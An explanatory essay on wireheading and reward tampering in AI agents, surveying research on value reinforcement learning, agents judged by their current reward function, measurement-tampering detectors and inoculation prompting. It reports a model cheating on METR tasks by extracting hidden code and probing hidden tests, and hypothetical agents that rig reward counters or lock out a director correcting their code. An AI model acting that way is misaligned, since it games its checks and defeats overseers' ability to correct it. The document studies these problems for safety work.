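The director could tell the AI what she wants, for example by giving it a reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that such a message is ambiguous in a way that an idealised agent can never resolve. A large reward is supposed to show that something about the world is satisfactory, but the agent has to work out what. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people. According to the paper, "no observation can refute that", and this conclusion gives the agent a reason to intervene in how it receives its reward.

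Suppose the weather AI is unsure whether the office wants high pressure or wants the AI to receive high rewards. Whenever the barometers worked properly, high pressure and high rewards occurred together. The AI could separate them by setting its own counter to 1 on a day of low pressure. It would learn that the counter can show 1 without high pressure, but not which of the two the office cares about. If the director then sent an angry note, the AI could ask the same kind of question about the note, whether she was satisfied by what it described or by sending it.

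One can object that an AI doesn't have to take seriously every hypothesis it can't refute. It may know a great deal about people before its first reward, including that offices seldom pay for weather control to see a large number in a counter. Cohen and colleagues write only that the agent *may* reach the conclusion. If both hypotheses predict the same observations, those observations don't change their relative probabilities, so an AI that starts 99 percent sure that the office wants high pressure will remain 99 percent sure.

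This reply is good but incomplete. Suppose honest pumping satisfies the office to degree 0.6 on either hypothesis. If the AI pumps and also sets its counter to 1, satisfaction is still 0.6 if the office wants pressure, but 1 if it wants high rewards. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for these hypotheses, the expected value is 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.604, slightly more than 0.6. So even a remote possibility gives the AI a reason to tamper if tampering has no downside. The reason disappears if the AI gives enough weight to the possibility that the office dislikes tampering, or if it needs an honest counter to find out how well the pumps are working. Both are plausible, but both depend on background knowledge that the AI can't get from the reward signal alone.

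### Three scores for the same model

In June 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported that a decision about what counted as success had changed a measurement by a factor of more than twenty (METR, 2026). METR was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than a hundred software tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). From how often the model completes tasks of different lengths, METR estimates its 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

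The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal what was in the hidden tests. METR could count such attempts in different ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
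|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent (three out of six) if we discard the attempts where it cheated, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon therefore seems to be below, exactly or above 20 hours, depending on how we score the same ten attempts.

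METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. Applying this definition requires knowing what the task disallows and what its designers expected. For example, extracting hidden source code could be the correct solution in a test of hacking skill.

Still, the choice isn't arbitrary, because METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, and nobody seriously supposes that it wanted the model to find the answers in a hidden file. Counting cheating as failure also measures how often the model solved the task as intended, while counting it as success measures how often it got a passing result by any means. Neither shows how often the model could have solved the task honestly, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly. Discarding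 the cheating attempts instead left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR also had to detect the cheating, which isn't always possible from the model's actions alone. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small detector on records of coding agents that were labeled for hacking. Given a hack and an honest attempt, it ranked the hack as more suspicious about 95 percent of the time. When they tested it on only the commands and their output, without the agents' written reasoning, the figure fell to 62 percent, where guessing would give 50. A detector trained without the reasoning reached 76 percent, so the actions provide some evidence. But many of the hacks it missed consisted of ordinary file searches that looked like honest work.

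METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. It adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts may affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR states that this didn't change its conclusions. METR still judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing systems. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test results that OpenAI had shared, because the runs couldn't show how capable the model was.

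## Whether preventing wireheading requires knowing the intended goal

If steel cages around a weather office's barometers stop its AI from building domes, they do so whether or not the definition of wireheading includes an unmet goal. So even if Armstrong is right that wireheading exists only relative to a goal, it doesn't follow that we need to know the goal to prevent it. We might also find a definition that leaves the goal out and still have no way to prevent wireheading without knowing the goal.

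Containment stops only the forms of tampering that someone has anticipated. More ambitious methods try to remove an agent's motive for tampering or to detect tampering of any kind. These methods differ in how much their designers must know about what people want.

### Armstrong's conjecture

At the end of his January post, Armstrong extended his claim to three approaches to AI safety that seem to spare designers the work of writing down human values. In value learning, an agent starts out unsure what people want and learns it from evidence, such as the rewards they give. A low-impact agent does its task while disturbing the rest of the world as little as possible. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Armstrong wrote that the more he dug into these areas, the more convinced he became that they need at least a partial specification of human values. He described this as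 a feeling and offered no proof.

Low impact, corrigibility and value learning each seem to require some knowledge of what people want. An AI that raises the air pressure moves an enormous number of air molecules, and it may also flood a village. If a measure of impact counts every change equally, the flood adds almost nothing to the total, so somebody has to tell the AI that villages matter more than the positions of molecules. A corrigible AI might talk the director out of switching it off, either by informing her with a true forecast or by tricking her with a doctored one. A designer who wants to forbid only the trick needs some view about which kinds of influence the director would accept. For value learning, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what a person wants.

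The word "partial" makes the conjecture hard to refute, because almost any design choice could count as a small part of a specification. It is more useful to ask what each particular remedy requires someone to know.

### Learning from a reward that the agent could fake

Everitt and Hutter proposed a form of value learning called value reinforcement learning. The agent treats its reward as evidence about what a person wants and tries to achieve whatever that is.

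This isn't enough to prevent wireheading. Suppose the weather AI assigns a probability of 2/3 to the office disliking storms and 1/3 to the office liking them. A calm day is worth 0 either way, and a storm is worth −1 if the office dislikes storms and 1 if it likes them. A storm therefore has an expected value of −1/3, so the AI should keep the weather calm. But it could cause a storm and fix its reward counter at 1. A reward of 1 during a storm fits only the hypothesis that the office likes storms, so the AI would conclude that the storm had been worth 1. If it values its plans by the conclusions it will reach afterwards, it will choose the storm and the rigged counter. Everitt and Hutter give the same numbers for a chess program that loses on purpose, and prove that an agent that values its plans this way is equivalent to an ordinary reward maximiser.

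Their remedy compares two of the agent's own predictions. Let B(*r* | *s*) be the probability that the agent will observe reward *r* in state *s*, allowing for anything it has done to the counter. Let C(*r* | *s*) be the total probability of the hypotheses on which *s* really is worth *r*. The agent may take an action only if, in every state *s* that the action could lead to,

B(*r* | *s*) = C(*r* | *s*) for every reward *r*.

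A storm with an honest counter passes this test, but the storm with the rigged counter fails it. The AI is certain that the rigged counter will show 1, so B is 1, but it assigns a probability of only 1/3 to the hypothesis that a storm is worth 1.

The constraint works because it prevents the agent from planning to change its own mind in a particular direction. Let *u* be a hypothesis about what the office wants, with prior probability C(*u*). After seeing reward *r*, the agent gives *u* the probability C(*u*)C(*r* | *s*, *u*)/C(*r* | *s*). If we average this over the rewards it expects to see, the B in the average cancels the C in the denominator:

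Σ B(*r* | *s*) C(*u*)C(*r* | *s*, *u*)/C(*r* | *s*) = Σ C(*u*)C(*r* | *s*, *u*) = C(*u*).

The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your belief about whether there is any, but seeing it should. They adapted the principle from one that Armstrong proposed in 2015. Under this principle, the agent values each permitted action using its current beliefs about what people want. The AI therefore values a storm at −1/3 and a calm day at 0, and keeps the weather calm.

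Nobody has to list the actions that count as wireheading or find the sensors in the agent's model of the world. But the proof that the agent avoids wireheading and learns what people want assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the counter is accurate, that at least one available action passes the test, and that the counter stays accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. The designer must also supply the hypotheses and their prior probabilities. Everitt and Hutter suggest extracting the probabilities from the rewards the agent predicts in a few states where people are sure the counter is accurate. In a small simulation with ten hypotheses and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen states were enough. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with a rigged reward, while for the constrained agent, under most settings, only states with accurate rewards passed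 the test.

A faulty counter can pass the test. Suppose the AI thinks it equally likely that the office likes and dislikes storms, and a crossed wire makes the counter show 1 for −1 and −1 for 1. Each number still appears with probability 1/2, so the constraint holds, but after one storm the AI will be certain of the wrong hypothesis. The AI has no motive to cross the wire, and Everitt and Hutter expect that tampering usually takes effort that an agent won't make without some benefit. This is plausible, though they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out accidents or tampering by someone else.

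Their proof also covers only an agent that acts once and receives one reward. Another gap is that, as Cohen and colleagues argued, no evidence can eliminate the hypothesis that the office simply wants a high number on the counter. The designer has to leave this hypothesis out or hope that its prior probability is too small to matter.

The designer doesn't need to know whether the office likes storms. He needs a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, some days on which the counter is known to have been accurate, and reason to think that the office doesn't want a high counter for its own sake. The counter's accuracy on those days is a fact about the equipment, but the other two requirements concern values. The example therefore doesn't refute Armstrong's conjecture, though the "partial specification" is much less than a statement of the goal.

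### Judging the future by today's reward function

A simpler remedy needs no hypotheses about what people want. An ordinary reward-maximising agent predicts its reward in each future state using the reward function that will be in force then. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that instead judge every future state by their current reward function. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code. If Θₜ is the reward function on day *t* and *k* is today, the ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future states Sₜ, while an agent using its current function maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

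Suppose the weather AI's code gives 0.6 for each day of pumping and nothing for an idle day. The AI could replace this code with a line that always gives 1, and stop pumping. An ordinary agent expects 1 a day from this plan. An agent that uses its current function doesn't use the new code to evaluate the plan. It predicts the weather without pumping and scores it 0 with its current code, so it keeps pumping.

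An AI has the same reason to protect a function that is wrong. If a programmer typed a minus sign by mistake and the code rewards low pressure, the AI will lower the pressure. If the director comes to correct the code, the AI can foresee that the correction would lead it to raise the pressure. The current code scores high pressure badly, so the AI has a reason to lock the door.

Everitt and colleagues avoid this with a second version of the agent, which plans as if it would always follow its current reward function. That agent has no reason either to keep the director out or to let her in. They compare these agents on the grid of rocks and diamonds, where the initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks and a visit to the user corrects it.

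| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Makes rocks and diamonds both worth +1 | It gathers both |
| Current function, allowing for later changes | Avoids the user and leaves the values alone | The error stays |
| Current function, ignoring later changes | Neither avoids the user nor alters the values | The error stays unless the agent's route passes the user |
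| Learns the intended function directly | Goes to the user as soon as possible, if it knows that her correction is trustworthy | The user corrects it |

The agent that ignores later changes can still make a correction useless. It pursues only its current objective, so a weather AI with the misplaced minus sign might scrap its pumps before the director arrives to correct the sign. The results for both versions also assume that the reward function affects only the agent's choices. If other agents can read the function, for example, an agent may have reason to rewrite it to show them that it will cooperate.

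The last agent in the table does better because it tries to find out what the user intended. But the designer has to specify in advance how the user's corrections relate to what she wants, since the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn this relation from data. The agent also has a motive to get more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

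Judging the future by today's reward function therefore removes one motive for tampering. This requires no knowledge of the goal, so it protects good and bad functions alike. It doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the function's inputs. If today's function scores barometer readings, it gives the domes the highest score. A reward function that examines everything the agent has done could prevent input tampering. On a version of the grid in which the agent can fake its observations, such a function could reward only an agent that moves one square up, then one to the right, and stops. Faking a diamond would earn no reward, but the function's designer would already have to know the solution, and Everitt and colleagues point out that it would usually be easier to program the agent to follow that route.

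### Is there a remedy for wireheading alone?

After reading Armstrong's second post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that he thought of wireheading as a fuzzy part of specification gaming, which he defined as getting a high reward in any way the designers didn't intend. He would be surprised by a solution that dealt with all wireheading but not with specification gaming, because he saw no feature separating wireheading from the rest of specification gaming that such a solution could use. He accepted that particular kinds of wireheading, such as reward tampering, have clear features and can have their own solutions, but he didn't usually expect these kinds to be the major sources of risk from AI.

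The behavior of agents that use their current reward function supports his concession. They have no motive to rewrite the function, which prevents one kind of tampering, but they will still exploit the function's flaws, for example by letting the pressure drop so that they can earn a reward for raising it again.

Value reinforcement learning is a more serious challenge to Shah's doubt. Its constraint covers every way of rigging the signal between the person who judges the outcome and the agent who receives the judgement. It doesn't cover gaming, because Everitt and Hutter assume that the person judges the true state correctly. But that assumption also excludes the case where the AI tricks a tester into pressing his button. The tester's signal is mistaken but reaches the agent unaltered, so the constraint, which checks only for a rigged signal, doesn't prevent this. Since this is one of Armstrong's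 central cases of wireheading, Shah's doubt still stands. Shah's view about where the main risks lie is a separate forecast, which one could reject while accepting that no single remedy covers all wireheading.

### Detecting tampering without the true answers

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, aims to detect tampering instead of removing the motive for it. It presents four sets of test cases in which several measurements should all indicate the same fact. The measurements are always right on a trusted set of easy cases, but on a harder, untrusted set they sometimes all indicate success when there was none. A detector must distinguish real successes from fake ones without access to the true answers for any untrusted case.

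In the simplest set, each case is a short computer program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault that initially holds a diamond. Three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears in their description. In one fake success, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has altered the vault so that the other two checks always pass. The other sets use stories about an AI with a profit target and an auditor to satisfy, texts with hidden properties, and functions that pass their tests without being correct.

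The most successful method on most of the sets used disagreements between measurements. If two checks indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered. The researchers trained a detector to tell such cases from trusted ones, and hoped it would also recognise cases where the interference had succeeded completely. It did better than simple methods on three sets and worse on the fourth, where the task was to find incorrect functions. On the diamond set, four methods beat the simple ones, although the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. These are old results from fairly small models, and no AI was trying to evade the detectors. The later tests of anomaly detectors on "quirky" models also had mixed results.

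The detectors require several measurements of the same quantity and a set of cases in which people trust those measurements. They don't require information about whether anyone wants the diamond to stay in the vault, so they are one remedy that relies on a measured quantity rather than a goal.

However, the researchers found a case that their approach can't handle. Suppose vandals try to jam the office's barometers and the AI fends them off. The readings are accurate, but they might easily have shown signs of interference, because somebody attempted it. Such signs would also have been likely if the AI had successfully tampered with the barometers itself. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers' own summary, also explains that an approach that looks for situations in which such signs were likely can't distinguish guarding from tampering. This matters because the office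 would like to reward the AI for guarding its barometers. The two cases differ in whether the readings still match the pressure, which is what the office wanted the detector to find out.

Roger and colleagues left one kind of program out of their final test, although it made up half of the generated data. In these programs the diamond was safe, but at least one measurement would have reported it safe even if it weren't. They pose the same problem as the AI that raises the pressure by ten units and reports thirty, because a detector of diamonds should pass them and a detector of tampering should flag them. The researchers excluded them because either kind of detector could remove the incentive to tamper.

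Even the name for a fake success depends on how the designers specified the reward. Suppose an AI fakes a diamond in the vault. Roger and colleagues would call this specification gaming if the designers had promised a reward for the *appearance* of a diamond, but reward tampering if they had promised it for a real one.

### Telling a model that the exploit is allowed

Unlike the remedies so far, inoculation prompting changes what the model is told to do during training. If the training data or the reward encourages some unwanted behaviour, the developers add an instruction asking for that behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model.

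In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to imitate fixed sets of responses. In one experiment, the responses were programs that passed a visible test by returning the expected value instead of solving the problem. A model trained on these programs with ordinary instructions learned to do the same. When the training instructions instead said that the code should work only on the provided test, the model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly under ordinary instructions. With two of the four wordings tried, it did better than it had before training, even though every program it trained on was a cheat. The researchers think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from those programs.

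Adding just any instruction doesn't produce this result. The researchers also tried instructions that had nothing to do with cheating, such as one forbidding a different programming language, and these did much worse. They got broadly similar results in three other experiments:

| What the training data taught | Result of asking for it during training |
|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance are always positive | With the best wording, the model regained most of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost |
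| The user's answer to a maths problem is always right | Most instructions saying that the user was right made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers |
| Persuasive replies to Reddit posts are abusive | Four of five instructions made the replies less abusive than a safety instruction added only at test time |

An instruction usually worked better the more strongly it produced the unwanted behaviour before training. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 both for the maths problems and for a second model trained on cheating programs. But the method is sensitive to wording. In the maths experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

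*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) attributes the effect to a kind of explaining away. Suppose a model cheats with probability 0.01 after an ordinary instruction and 0.5 after an instruction to cheat. To make cheating certain, training has to multiply its probability by 100 in the first case but only by 2 in the second. The instruction to cheat already accounts for a factor of 50, so training pushes the model less toward cheating unprompted.

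Inoculation prompting has also been effective on a much larger scale. In November 2025, Anthropic published results on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of misbehaviour starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. The results came from the kind of reinforcement learning Anthropic uses to train its own models. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training Claude.

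The unwanted behaviour can still come back. A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models that learned to write insecure code while an instruction called them malicious and evil. They behaved well by default, but the instruction "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and even "You write secure code" did so to some degree. In the *Conditional misalignment* experiments, inoculated models also kept a broad tendency to misbehave, which cues resembling the training data could trigger. The paper leaves open why the method seemed to work so much better at Anthropic. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that, in two Qwen2.5 models, an instruction was more likely to revive the behaviour if it put the model into an internal state close to the one it had been in during training. Similarity of wording predicted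 this less well. This evidence is correlational, so the similar state may not cause the behaviour to return.

To use the method, developers have to know which behaviour they don't want and describe it well enough for the model to produce it. They don't need a full account of what they do want. For example, an instruction to pass only the visible test doesn't specify what a good program would be like. This again fits the weak form of Armstrong's conjecture, since a description of one exploit is a small part of a specification of values.

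Inoculation prompting also resembles Armstrong's story of the tester and the inspector, in that the behaviour stays the same while the goal changes. The model trains on the same cheating programs with or without the added instruction, but it learns different things from them. A program that cheats against instructions is evidence that the model cheats, but an obedient model would also write a cheating program if asked to.

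But here only the goal in the instruction changes. The developers don't share that goal and want working programs throughout. The lone builder's secret change of mind could affect whether the AI counted as wireheading on Armstrong's account, but not what the AI learned from tricking the tester, because its training didn't reflect her new wish.

Telling a model that the exploit is acceptable doesn't always help, either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compares two ways of doing so. When instructions during training presented cheating as compatible with being a well-behaved model, the trained models scored about as well on tests of misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. The other method was to first train a model on made-up documents that taught it the same thing. The model then professed this belief, even under adversarial questioning, and viewed its own cheating more favourably,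 but the documents didn't protect it from emergent misalignment when it learned to cheat.
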